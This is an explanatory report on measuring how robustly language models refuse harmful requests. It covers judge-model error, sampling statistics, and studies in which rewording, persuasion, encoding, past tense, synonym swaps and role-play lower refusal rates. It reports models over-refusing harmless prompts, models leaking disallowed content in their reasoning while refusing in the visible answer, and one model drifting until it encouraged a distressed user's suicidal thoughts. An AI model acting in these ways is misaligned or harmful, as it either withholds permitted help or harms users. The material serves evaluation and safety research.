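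Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 2026). The index draws on four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals. Two models with quite different rates can get the same score, so anyone choosing a model should look at both rates.

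The company runs open-weight models locally, without the filters called safety classifiers. It tests closed models through their developers' services, which may include such filters, so a difference in results between an open and a closed model may be due entirely to the filters rather than to training.

Artificial Analysis also limits the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out ideological preference, bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context matters a lot. This avoids most of the difficulty of deciding which variants are fair, but it also means the index is not useful for testing a trained position.

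### Fixing the settings and sampling

A comparison should keep the chat template and system prompt the same unless they are being tested. Otherwise, even results from benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry describes two versions of that benchmark. The original wraps its requests in 16 attack methods and grades the answers with one classifier, while a later leaderboard sends the requests directly and uses a different classifier.

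Testers should set the temperature to the value people will use when they run the model. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. This makes results easier to reproduce, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. For example, a model that refuses one item 60% of the time and another 97.8% of the time may refuse both every time at zero, which hides a large difference.

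Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical results. Between 5% and 12% of Larsen's prompts, depending on the model, still received different labels across five runs, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1.0. He attributes the variation at zero to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent grading.

Larsen also found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. He recommends one sample per prompt at zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Those samples are enough to show what the model usually does, but far too few to find its occasional responses, which are often what matters for a safety refusal.

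At the 97.8% refusal rate from the worked example on fine-tuning, a tester who draws ten samples has about a 20% chance of seeing at least one answer (1 − 0.978¹⁰). With a hundred samples, the chance rises to 89%. Ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level, and a hundred out of a hundred with one as low as 97%.

Testers don't need to sample responses when the model answers with a single token, such as a letter in a forced-choice questionnaire, because they can read the probability of each letter directly from an open-weight model.

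### What to record

Testers need at least four categories to score a steered model's responses: answer, open refusal, deflection and false statement. For matters of opinion, a label for the side the model took replaces "false statement". Open refusals and deflections need separate categories because rewording a prompt may turn one into the other, and a tester who merges them would miss the change.

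Responses often fall between categories, so the tester needs written rules for classifying them. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a disclaimer followed by the requested harmful content counts as compliance, a reply on the subject without the usable details counts as a refusal, and a reply that only asks the user to clarify a harmless request counts as ambiguous. Ambiguous replies stay in the total but count neither as compliance with a harmful request nor as refusal of a harmless one. A model that only asked questions would therefore get a perfect score on both measures, so the tester should also report the share of ambiguous replies.

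Some models write out their reasoning before the visible answer. In tests of three open-weight models, the cloud company Ubicloud found cases where a model refused in its visible answer but included the secret or disallowed content in its reasoning. Anyone running the weights can read the reasoning, so the tester should score it separately.

### How keyword rules and judge models err

The easiest scorer to run is a keyword rule, like the one Du and colleagues used to count responses that opened with a phrase such as "I can't". A keyword rule misses deflections and refusals that use phrases not on its list. It also counts a response as a refusal if the model apologises and then helps. These errors are especially damaging in a test of rewording, because a role-play frame changes how the model phrases its refusals. For example, a model playing a pirate is unlikely to refuse with "I cannot assist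 with that request".

Judge models handle this much better. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models refuse, the judge agreed with human graders on the basic label for 95 of 100 responses. It also agreed on whether the refusal was explicit for 76 of the 77 responses that didn't comply. The judge in *Blind Refusal* closely matched two human reviewers on whether a response helped, deflected or refused outright, but it reported more engagement with the user's argument and more harm than they did.

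False statements are harder to grade than refusals. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests whether models invent software packages and functions that don't exist. In a set of 138 human-labelled responses, its judge model found every refusal, but 11% of the responses it marked as inventions were not inventions. When the judge and humans agreed that a response was an invention, they agreed on the kind of invention only 67% of the time. A judge grading answers about June 1989 will need a written account of the event to compare them with. It may also need to be a different developer's model, since a Chinese judge model may have had the same training as the model under test.

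Judges also err in different directions. For *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-centred model Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, by up to twenty to one for Fanar, while ChatGPT did the opposite. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared four judges with human graders and found agreement of 0.74 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders reached only 0.80 with each other on whether a response complied, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic goal.

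A judge can agree with human graders on most responses and still make enough errors of one kind to ruin a result. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared its judge with human graders on 500 responses and found 90.8% agreement. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 responses that humans called unsafe, but it marked 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe. All 43 were refusals that went on to explain the danger or suggest a legitimate alternative.

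Two numbers describe such a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses it catches, here 98.4%, and its specificity is the share of safe responses it passes, here 86.3%. The rate it reports is

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If a model gives unsafe responses 2% of the time, this judge would report about 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of responses, estimating both numbers from it and solving the equation for the true rate:

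true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction recovers the 2% rate, but with a wide margin of error. A specificity estimated from 314 responses is uncertain by about 4 percentage points, which makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 4.5 points, more than twice the rate itself. When failures are rare, it is better for people to read every response the judge flags, plus a random sample of the others to look for failures the judge missed.

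Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's accuracy on one model may not carry over to another. He measures a judge's quality by the denominator of the correction formula, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on those from a Qwen model and only 0.09 on those from a Gemma model. Applying one model's correction to both can reverse which model looks better.

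Fiedler studied correct and incorrect exam answers, but the same thing could easily happen between a plain question and a role-play. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* gives some evidence of this. Its human grades mostly matched the judge's but showed a larger effect for one model under one attack. The human-labelled sample should therefore include responses to every kind of variant.

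Judge errors inflate the flip rate in particular. Suppose a model refuses all five wordings of each item, and the judge mislabels 5% of responses at random. Then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of the items would get at least one wrong label and appear to flip. Larsen had two judges grade the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The share of prompts that changed label across runs was 32% with one judge and 27% with the other.

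### Ordinary sensitivity to wording

Rewording also changes models' answers to questions that nobody trained them to refuse. Navarro Carranza had Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answer about 600 school-level multiple-choice science questions, each in its original wording and in a paraphrase written by the other model. Accuracy was 0.06 to 0.10 lower on the paraphrases. On the easier set, Qwen fell from 0.90 to 0.84 and Mistral from 0.84 to 0.74.

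Romanou and colleagues applied a wider range of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. Word-level changes include typos and extra spaces, padding puts characters such as quotation marks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

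| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing barely lowered the scores of the open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested, which seems to contradict Navarro Carranza's results. Differences in the paraphrases may explain much of this. Navarro Carranza used models with 7 billion parameters to write his, and they sometimes changed the meaning, which may have caused part of the drop he found. Romanou and colleagues used the much stronger GPT-4o, and they suspect that paraphrases written by a model standardise the language and make questions easier. Variants written by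 people may therefore be a harder test.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that wording changes account for roughly half the variance in most open-weight models' results. But they ran each prompt only once, so that share includes any variation that would have appeared without rewording.

A test of refusals needs two baselines from the same model. The first is how often items flip when the tester repeats the original wording the same number of times. If 20% of items flip across five wordings and 18% flip across five repeats, rewording has had hardly any effect. The second is how often ordinary factual questions flip under the same kinds of rewording. If refusals flip no more often than factual answers, they may still be too fragile to rely on, but the cause is probably not specific to the refusal training.

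The tester should also count flips in each direction separately. In Navarro Carranza's study, a minority of the changed answers went from wrong to right. If 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 7 points even though at least 13% of answers changed.

### Why 5,000 responses are not 5,000 observations

A test with 100 items, 5 wordings and 10 samples of each produces 5,000 responses. If they are treated as independent, the standard error at a refusal rate of 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000), or 0.42 percentage points, and the 95% interval is only about ±0.8 points.

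But the 50 responses to one item resemble each other. If the model firmly refuses an item, the fiftieth refusal adds almost no information about how it would treat a different request. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a formula from survey research for the size of this problem, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of responses per item and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same item. With m = 50 and an invented ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, so the 5,000 responses are equivalent to about 318 independent ones and the interval widens to ±3.3 points. If every item gave the same result all 50 times, ρ would be 1 and the test would have only 100 independent observations. Such differences are realistic, since Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one popular reading test.

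The simplest remedy is to average the 50 responses to each item and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does the equivalent by repeatedly resampling whole items at random, each with all its responses. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits a statistical model with a separate adjustment for each group of related questions. For a rewording test, that model would also need an adjustment for each wording, because ten samples of one wording are more alike than samples of different wordings. According to *GYROval*, such corrections are too small when there are fewer than about 50 groups, so conclusions from a 20-item test need extra caution.

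Extra money is therefore usually better spent on new items than on more samples per item. In one of Miller's examples, where the items are spread evenly in difficulty, going from one sample per item to four halves the variance of the result, but no number of samples can reduce it by more than two thirds. Adding items can keep reducing the variance beyond that limit.

When comparing two wordings, the tester should subtract one refusal rate from the other for each item and analyse the differences. This removes the variation caused by some items being easier to refuse than others. If a tester compares twenty kinds of rewording this way and none has any effect, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level, assuming the comparisons are independent. The analysis must therefore correct for the number of comparisons.

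All these intervals assume correct scores. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists the evaluator model's errors as a source of uncertainty, along with the choice of prompts and the variation between responses. More samples won't reduce the evaluator's consistent errors.

### Average, flip rate or worst case

Suppose we test two models on 100 harmful requests, each worded five ways, and each model always gives the same response to the same wording. Model A answers five of the requests in every wording and refuses the rest. Model B answers 25 of the requests, but each in only one wording.

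| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate | 95% | 95% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 25% |
| Items the model refuses in all five wordings | 95% | 75% |

The average suits ordinary use, provided the test wordings resemble what users write. It also suits false refusals, since each one wastes a little of a user's time. The flip rate suits positions, because a reader who wants to know if a model holds a view cares most about whether that view survives rewording. The flip rate should never be reported alone, because a model that answers every harmful request has a flip rate of zero.

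The worst case matters when a single answer can cause harm or when someone can keep trying. Cao and colleagues, cited by Romanou and colleagues, argue that performance on the worst wording is more informative than the average. If a model refuses each of five wordings 95% of the time, independently, it refuses all five for only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of items. Responses to real wordings are rarely independent, so the same 95% rate for each wording can produce a figure anywhere from 75% (model B) to 95% (model A). The tester therefore has to count the items for which the model refused every wording.

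The worst-case score also drops as the tester samples more responses. If the tester takes ten samples of each of five wordings, and each of the 50 responses independently has a 95% chance of being a refusal, the model will refuse all 50 times for only about 8% of items. A worst-case score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of wordings and samples, and two models' scores are comparable only if both models were sampled the same number of times per item.

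## Rewording requests that should be refused

If a benchmark words all its harmful requests in one style, its results can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the wording. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) therefore varies the two independently. It has 440 requests phrased as instructions, ten on each of 44 topics from harassment to legal advice, and 20 rewrites of each request, which add 8,800 more. Six of the variations change the writing style, for example to slang or to a question. Five add a persuasive argument, such as an appeal to an authority. Four put the text into a code such as Morse, and five translate it.

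A response counts as compliance if it gives substantial help with the request, even after a disclaimer, and as a refusal otherwise. The scorer is a small language model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels. It agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.37 for keyword matching.

They ran 56 models on the original requests and eight of them on the variations. The table gives the refusal rate for the original wording and the change in percentage points for most of the variations that stay in plain English. A minus sign means fewer refusals. The starting rates look low partly because most models help freely with some of the topics, such as legal advice.

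| Model | Original | Question | Slang | Misspellings | Technical terms | Persuasion (range of five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | −2 | −12 | −5 | −19 | −52 to −65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | +1 | −3 | 0 | −15 | −37 to −64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78% | −2 | −5 | −8 | −10 | −23 to −38 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65% | +1 | −9 | −1 | −10 | −27 to −45 |
| Gemma-7B | 82% | +1 | +4 | −12 | −17 | −49 to −67 |
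| Vicuna-7B | 65% | +8 | +4 | +2 | −13 | −22 to −42 |
| Mistral-7B | 33% | +13 | +11 | −2 | −16 | −5 to −22 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 32% | +11 | 0 | −1 | −8 | 0 to −23 |

Six of the eight models refused more often when the request was phrased as a question. For three of the six, the difference was only one percentage point, or about four requests out of 440. Each request got one response, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run could easily reverse a difference that small. The rises of 8 to 13 points for Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat are less likely to be due to chance. Slang raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others, and technical vocabulary was the only change of style that lowered them in every model.

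Persuasion had by far the largest effect. Mistral and OpenChat refused few requests to begin with, which makes them look the most resistant to it. In Mistral's worst case, its refusal rate fell from 33% to 11%, a drop of 1.4 in log-odds. Gemma's fell from 82% to 15%, a drop of 3.3, so Gemma was more sensitive than Mistral even allowing for its higher starting rate.

Most models had refusal rates near 100% on encoded requests because they couldn't read the code and wrote nonsense, which counts as a refusal. GPT-4o could evidently read two of the four codes, and it complied with requests in those two 12 and 16 percentage points more often than with plain-text requests. A weak model's perfect refusal score on encoded requests is therefore not evidence of good refusal training.

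### Newer open-weight models

Two years later, Latif, Dailey and colleagues ran all 20 variations on 17 model configurations in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 87% of the original requests but only 8.5% in the variation it refused least. Qwen3, tested at four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, refused 5% to 7% of requests in the worst variation, and only 1% to 2% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

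Each of the eight 2024 models still refused between 3% and 40% of requests under the variation that lowered its refusal rate most, counting role-play and translation as variations. These results give no sign that small open models have become more robust to rewording, and they do not cover large models. Latif and colleagues also point out that a maximum over 20 styles reflects the most effective style tested, not ordinary use.

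VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained heavily for reasoning, looks better than the other models in the rerun, refusing 41% of requests in its worst variation, but some of these apparent refusals may be responses that never reached a final answer. On the original SORRY-Bench requests, it reached one only 82% of the time.

Rates from different scorers can't be compared. Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 23% of requests in their original wording according to SORRY-Bench's own scorer, but 5.5% according to a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5. By SORRY-Bench's scorer, Qwen2.5-1.5B refuses more reliably than Opus.

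Much smaller edits also reduce refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmful requests that a model refused and replaced the single word that contributed most to the refusal with a synonym that has no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points in all eight open-weight models they tested, which came from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 families.

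The edit was possible for only 64% of the requests. For a quarter of them, the alarming word has no harmless-sounding synonym because it is what the request is about. A judge model's harmfulness scores for the responses rose by at most 4 points, so many of the requests that were no longer refused must have received answers with little harmful content. A tester who counts only refusals would overstate the danger of this rewording.

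### Wordings missing from the training examples

Changing a request's grammar can matter as much as changing its vocabulary. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that refusal training often failed to carry over to requests reworded in the past tense.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's service, to refuse the reworded requests. They reworded 50 harmful requests several times each, using the tense that had bypassed refusals, and paired all 394 results with a stock refusal. Ordinary conversations made up the rest of the training data. They tested the model on 50 other harmful requests, with 20 attempts at each. The last column shows refusals of harmless requests on similar topics.

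| Share of reworded refusals in the training data | Requests answered in at least one of 20 attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The remedy also worked on requests that were not in the training data, so the model had no difficulty recognising harm in the new tense. Apparently it had seen too few examples of that tense. Refusal training thus seems to generalise fairly well across topics within one style of wording, but less well across styles. A developer who collects ten thousand harmful requests on many topics, all phrased as direct instructions, has still covered only one style.

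Adding examples of every style does not fully solve the problem, because nobody can list all the styles in advance. The experiment also tested the model only on the kind of rewording it had trained on. At 5% the gap had closed, but the model wrongly refused 22% of harmless requests, up from 3%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve this trade-off, which is plausible because the training set was crude, with 394 examples that all had the same answer.

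### How stock phrases tie refusals to single words

The identical answer may be part of the problem. Many refusals in safety training data combine a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") with a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two. They used base models, so that earlier refusal training would not interfere, and fine-tuned each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Different versions of the safety examples contained the statement and reason together, the statement alone, or the reason alone. The requests were the same in every version, and the text was kept the same as far as possible.

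All versions taught the models to refuse harmful requests. They differed on harmless questions that contain a dangerous-looking word, such as how to blow up a balloon. On XSTest, a set of such questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a proper answer 39% of the time after training on the statement and reason together, 48% after the statement alone, and 71% after the reason alone. When training used both, moving the statement from the beginning of the response to the end raised the rate from 39% to 60%. Reasons that named the requested act worked better (80%) than reasons that referred only to "such a request" (66%).

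Kim and Kim then tested which words in a question drove the response by removing one word at a time and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. They sorted the most influential words in 79 harmless XSTest questions by hand. After training on reasons alone, these words carried the question's meaning in 78 of the questions. After training on both statement and reason, they did so in only 7, while in 48 the influential word was the risky-looking one and in 24 it was a word with hardly any content.

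Two further experiments show why the statement has this effect. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the share of proper answers fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with a real refusal statement. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, so much of the drop comes from using one fixed opening for all safety examples. When they used 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of one, the share was 55%.

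In the other experiment, they attached the refusal statement only to training examples that contained a chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot", about 51 of the 256. They did this for five words in turn and tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word. Every model answered fewer questions containing its own word than any of the other models did. Compared with training on reasons alone, the drops ranged from 6 points (three questions) to 24. The largest drop, for "money", is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the models trained on the other four words also lost 18 points on those questions.

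The findings fit what Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues reported about opening tokens. If every refusal starts with the same few tokens, the model can meet most of the training objective by choosing correctly between two openings, often from a single word in the request. A refusal that opens with a reason, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", forces the model to use more of the request before it writes anything. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and no single experiment establishes it.

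Dropping the statement makes the model slightly less safe. Mistral-7B complied with 1% and 0% of requests in two sets of harmful requests after training on statement and reason, and with 4% and 6% after training on reasons alone. After training on reasons that named the act, it complied with 6% and 8%. On four benchmarks of adversarial requests, however, the two main versions were within a point of each other on average. Commercial developers train on far more than 256 examples, so the size of these effects in released models is unknown.

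Stock refusal phrases were common in released models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 72% of the 144 refusals GPT-4o gave without a reason were identical, and Llama 3.1 also used a fixed formula. Newer models gave more varied refusals and included reasons. If Kim and Kim are right, that change should have reduced false refusals.

### Harmless questions with an alarming word

False refusals and failures on reworded harmful requests can have the same cause. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the term "refusal trigger" for any cue in the training requests that comes to elicit a refusal. Some triggers are themselves harmful, but others are innocent words that happened to appear in harmful requests. A model that relies on triggers will refuse a harmless question that contains one and may answer a harmful request that lacks one. More safety training of the same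 kind doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it can increase refusals of harmless lookalikes along with refusals of harmful requests, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes.

Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one word with a synonym, which cut refusals by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that played no part in the refusal changed the rate by 2 points at most. They also added an unrelated offensive word to the end of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. This raised refusals by 37 points more than adding a neutral word did, and in nearly all of these refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request.

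To find out whether each alarming word works separately, the researchers compared the model's internal values just before the answer begins, in prompts with an alarming word and prompts with a neutral one. Most alarming words shifted the values in nearly the same direction. Adding that shift through activation steering, with no alarming word in the prompt, raised refusals in all eight models by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting it removed 41% to 92% of an inserted word's effect. Many alarming words therefore seem to trigger a common mechanism in the models.

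Trigger words vary between models, so a list from one model is a poor guide to another. Zhang and colleagues ranked tens of thousands of English words in eight models by the shift each word causes. The ranking for Qwen3.5-4B had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with those for the other seven models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

False refusals have become much rarer in newer models. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts and gave them to nine models. The two Llama 2 models refused about 60% of the prompts, while Qwen 3 8B refused 4.7%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which probably undercounts newer models' more varied refusals, but that could hardly account for such a large gap.

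Anonto and colleagues mainly studied whether a model refuses one phrasing of a request but accepts a close paraphrase. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted ones and counted how often a combined score of the differences passed 0.75. About half of Llama 2's refusals passed, against 0.4% of Qwen 3's. This overstates the contrast, because the average scores were 0.75 and 0.67 and the cut-off falls right at Llama 2's average. They also conclude that refusals near risky wording are more consistent than others, since 28% of them passed the cut-off, compared with about 60% in some low-risk groups. However, the rate was 27% for low-risk paraphrases that shared equally few words with the original prompt, so overlap in wording explains the difference better than risk does.

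Older test sets of harmless prompts have become too easy to reveal the false refusals that remain. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), current models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless XSTest questions but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Some apparent refusals come from filters. On another set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), false refusals also varied with the persona in the prompt, so wording is only one influence on the rate.

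### When a rewording changes the likely intent

One could argue that many of these rewordings change more than the surface of a request. Someone who asks how a crime happened is more likely to be a student of history than someone who asks for instructions, so it may be sensible for a model to answer only the historical question. Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider this explanation. Models answered requests about the future less often than requests about the past. This could be because models treat history as more benign or because their training data contained more harmful requests about the future, and the results don't show which.

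Some variations change more than the wording. SORRY-Bench's largest effects come from persuasive arguments, which are its least superficial changes because they give the model new information about the user or the purpose. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty with phrases that hint at avoiding detection. Deleting such a phrase from a harmless prompt lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points, but they rightly don't count this as keeping the meaning, since the phrase is evidence of what the user wants.

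But intent matters less if the scorer judges a response by what someone could do with it outside the chat. SORRY-Bench counts a response as a failure only if it gives substantial help, so a general historical account should not be one. If the judge marks such accounts as failures anyway, the reply becomes somewhat more convincing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the OpenAI o1 answers their judges had marked as failures were too general to be of much use.

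The reply also can't explain the effects of misspellings or dialect, which give no information about a user's purpose. Misspellings lowered Gemma-7B's refusal rate by 12 points, and uncommon dialects lowered GPT-4o's by 14. Models also don't respond reliably to purpose when a prompt does mention it. Zhang and colleagues added single words suggesting an educational, professional, defensive or fictional setting to harmful requests, and none of these groups of words lowered refusals measurably. The ten words ranked lowest in their scan lowered refusals by 19 points, though none of them indicated why the user was asking.

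## Role-play, system prompts and chat templates

A system prompt or role-play frame can change who seems to be speaking, and so change the answer to the same question. A different chat template can also change the answer, and people who run a model locally sometimes alter the template without noticing.

### Which speaker the model predicts

Pretraining text contains the words of many different speakers, in novels, interviews, forum threads and court transcripts. To predict the next words well, a base model must use clues about who is speaking, since a doctor and a pirate would finish "For a headache, I recommend" differently. Fine-tuning then trains the model to respond as one particular speaker, a helpful AI assistant.

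A role-play instruction makes a different speaker more likely. As a simplification, suppose that each response comes either from the assistant or from the character in the role-play. Then

P(refusal) = P(assistant) × P(refusal | assistant) + P(character) × P(refusal | character)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant refuses a request 98% of the time and the character refuses it 30% of the time. If the role-play frame makes the two speakers equally likely, the overall refusal rate drops to 64%. The weights and the assistant's own refusal rate haven't changed, but only half of the responses now come from the assistant.

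Models can also blend an assigned role with their usual identity as an assistant. A model told to act as a lawyer may offer legal advice while still calling itself a language model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled role-play as full, partial or none in *The Assistant Axis*.

The researchers compared the internal values of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B when the models acted as the assistant and when they played other characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt. For every role, they averaged the internal values over the responses that expressed the role well enough. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages varied most.

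In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultants and reviewers. With no role assigned, the models were almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average for the default assistant minus the average for the fully played roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the main one.

The directions in the base version of Gemma were nearly identical to those in the fine-tuned version, so fine-tuning probably uses a distinction that pretraining had already produced. The base model processed responses written by the fine-tuned one, so the result shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but not that it would produce the assistant by default.

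Lu and colleagues also used activation steering to test whether the axis affects behaviour. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim to be the assigned character, and pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Keeping the internal values along the axis within their normal range reduced harmful responses, including responses to role-play prompts designed to defeat refusals. The axis therefore influences behaviour and is not just a by-product of the wording, but it is far from a complete description of a model's state. All the persona directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in internal values on ordinary chats.

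A model can leave the assistant role without being told to. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to that role, but conversations about the model's own nature, or with emotionally vulnerable users, moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted over many turns and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Single-question tests would miss this kind of failure.

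### Personas and false refusals

Merely mentioning a type of person can also cause refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* asked 16 open-weight models how a particular person, such as a Muslim person or a transgender woman, would label a text. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and date from 2024 or earlier. The study used 15 such personas, based on gender, race, religion and disability, and nine wordings of the prompt. The three tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to rate how polite a text is, and to rate how offensive a text is. None of these requests is harmful, so every refusal was a false refusal.

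The models refused 1.4% of the logic prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never did. In a statistical analysis, the choice of model had the largest influence on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Averaged over the politeness and offensiveness tasks, the refusal rate was highest for the persona of a Black person (14.7%) and lowest for that of an able-bodied person (4.2%).

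The low rank for wording is misleading for some models. The nine wordings included three response formats: one let the model explain itself, one asked for only a label, and one added that it had to choose. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the time when it could explain itself but only 17% on average over the three formats, so it must have refused almost nothing in the other two. The same is true of Gemma 2 9B, which refused 40% of the time when it could explain itself and 13% on average.

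These two models also refused almost nothing on that task when the prompt mentioned no persona, so their refusals depended on the persona and the free format together. A tester who used only multiple-choice prompts would have concluded that personas had no effect on them. A ranking that treats each influence separately across all 16 models can't show this combined effect.

Some of the counted refusals may have been answers. The researchers identified refusals by searching for opening phrases, including "no,". Several prompts asked whether a person *would* choose one of the labels, so a direct answer could begin with that word.

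Newer models refused less often in the Qwen and Llama families. On the offensiveness task, the Qwen2.5 models refused at most 0.2% of prompts and the Llama 3.2 models at most 1.9%. In the Gemma family, the refusal rate rose from 0.2% for both first-generation models to between 2% and 13% for the second generation.

### Longer role-play and political positions

Role-play can also draw out a position that a direct question doesn't. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) compares direct political questions with 20 role-play scenarios, each in four stages. In one scenario, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model to sue, crime falls while the model's character gets a warning for a minor offence, and finally the system wrongly flags the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model writes its private thoughts and its response. Afterwards it steps out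 of the role and comments on what it did.

The eight models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Three judge models scored how firmly each response committed to a position, from 0 for no position to 5 for a strong position with a promise to act. The average score rose from 3.1 for direct questions to 4.5 in the role-play. It peaked at 4.75 in the third stage, which imposes a deadline and asks what is non-negotiable. Part of the increase therefore comes from prompts that explicitly ask for commitment.

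The judges also rated ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority, and these ratings combine into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). No model moved more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. Seven of the eight models leaned left, though some only slightly, given that the judges scored a control response written to be balanced at 15.5.

The claim that broad tendencies stayed stable is plausible, but the measurements are rough. *PoliticsBench* gives DeepSeek's average score as 37 in one place and 22 in another, a gap almost twice as large as the biggest shift between stages. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average over 20 topics. Llama, for example, shifted towards supporting a carbon tax during the scenario on that topic.

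Rewording the scenarios changed the results more in the later stages, where the spread in trait scores grew by about 1.1 points on a 20-point scale. The longer role-play thus produced firmer answers that were harder to reproduce. A tester using this method needs several rewordings of every scenario, each the same length as the original.

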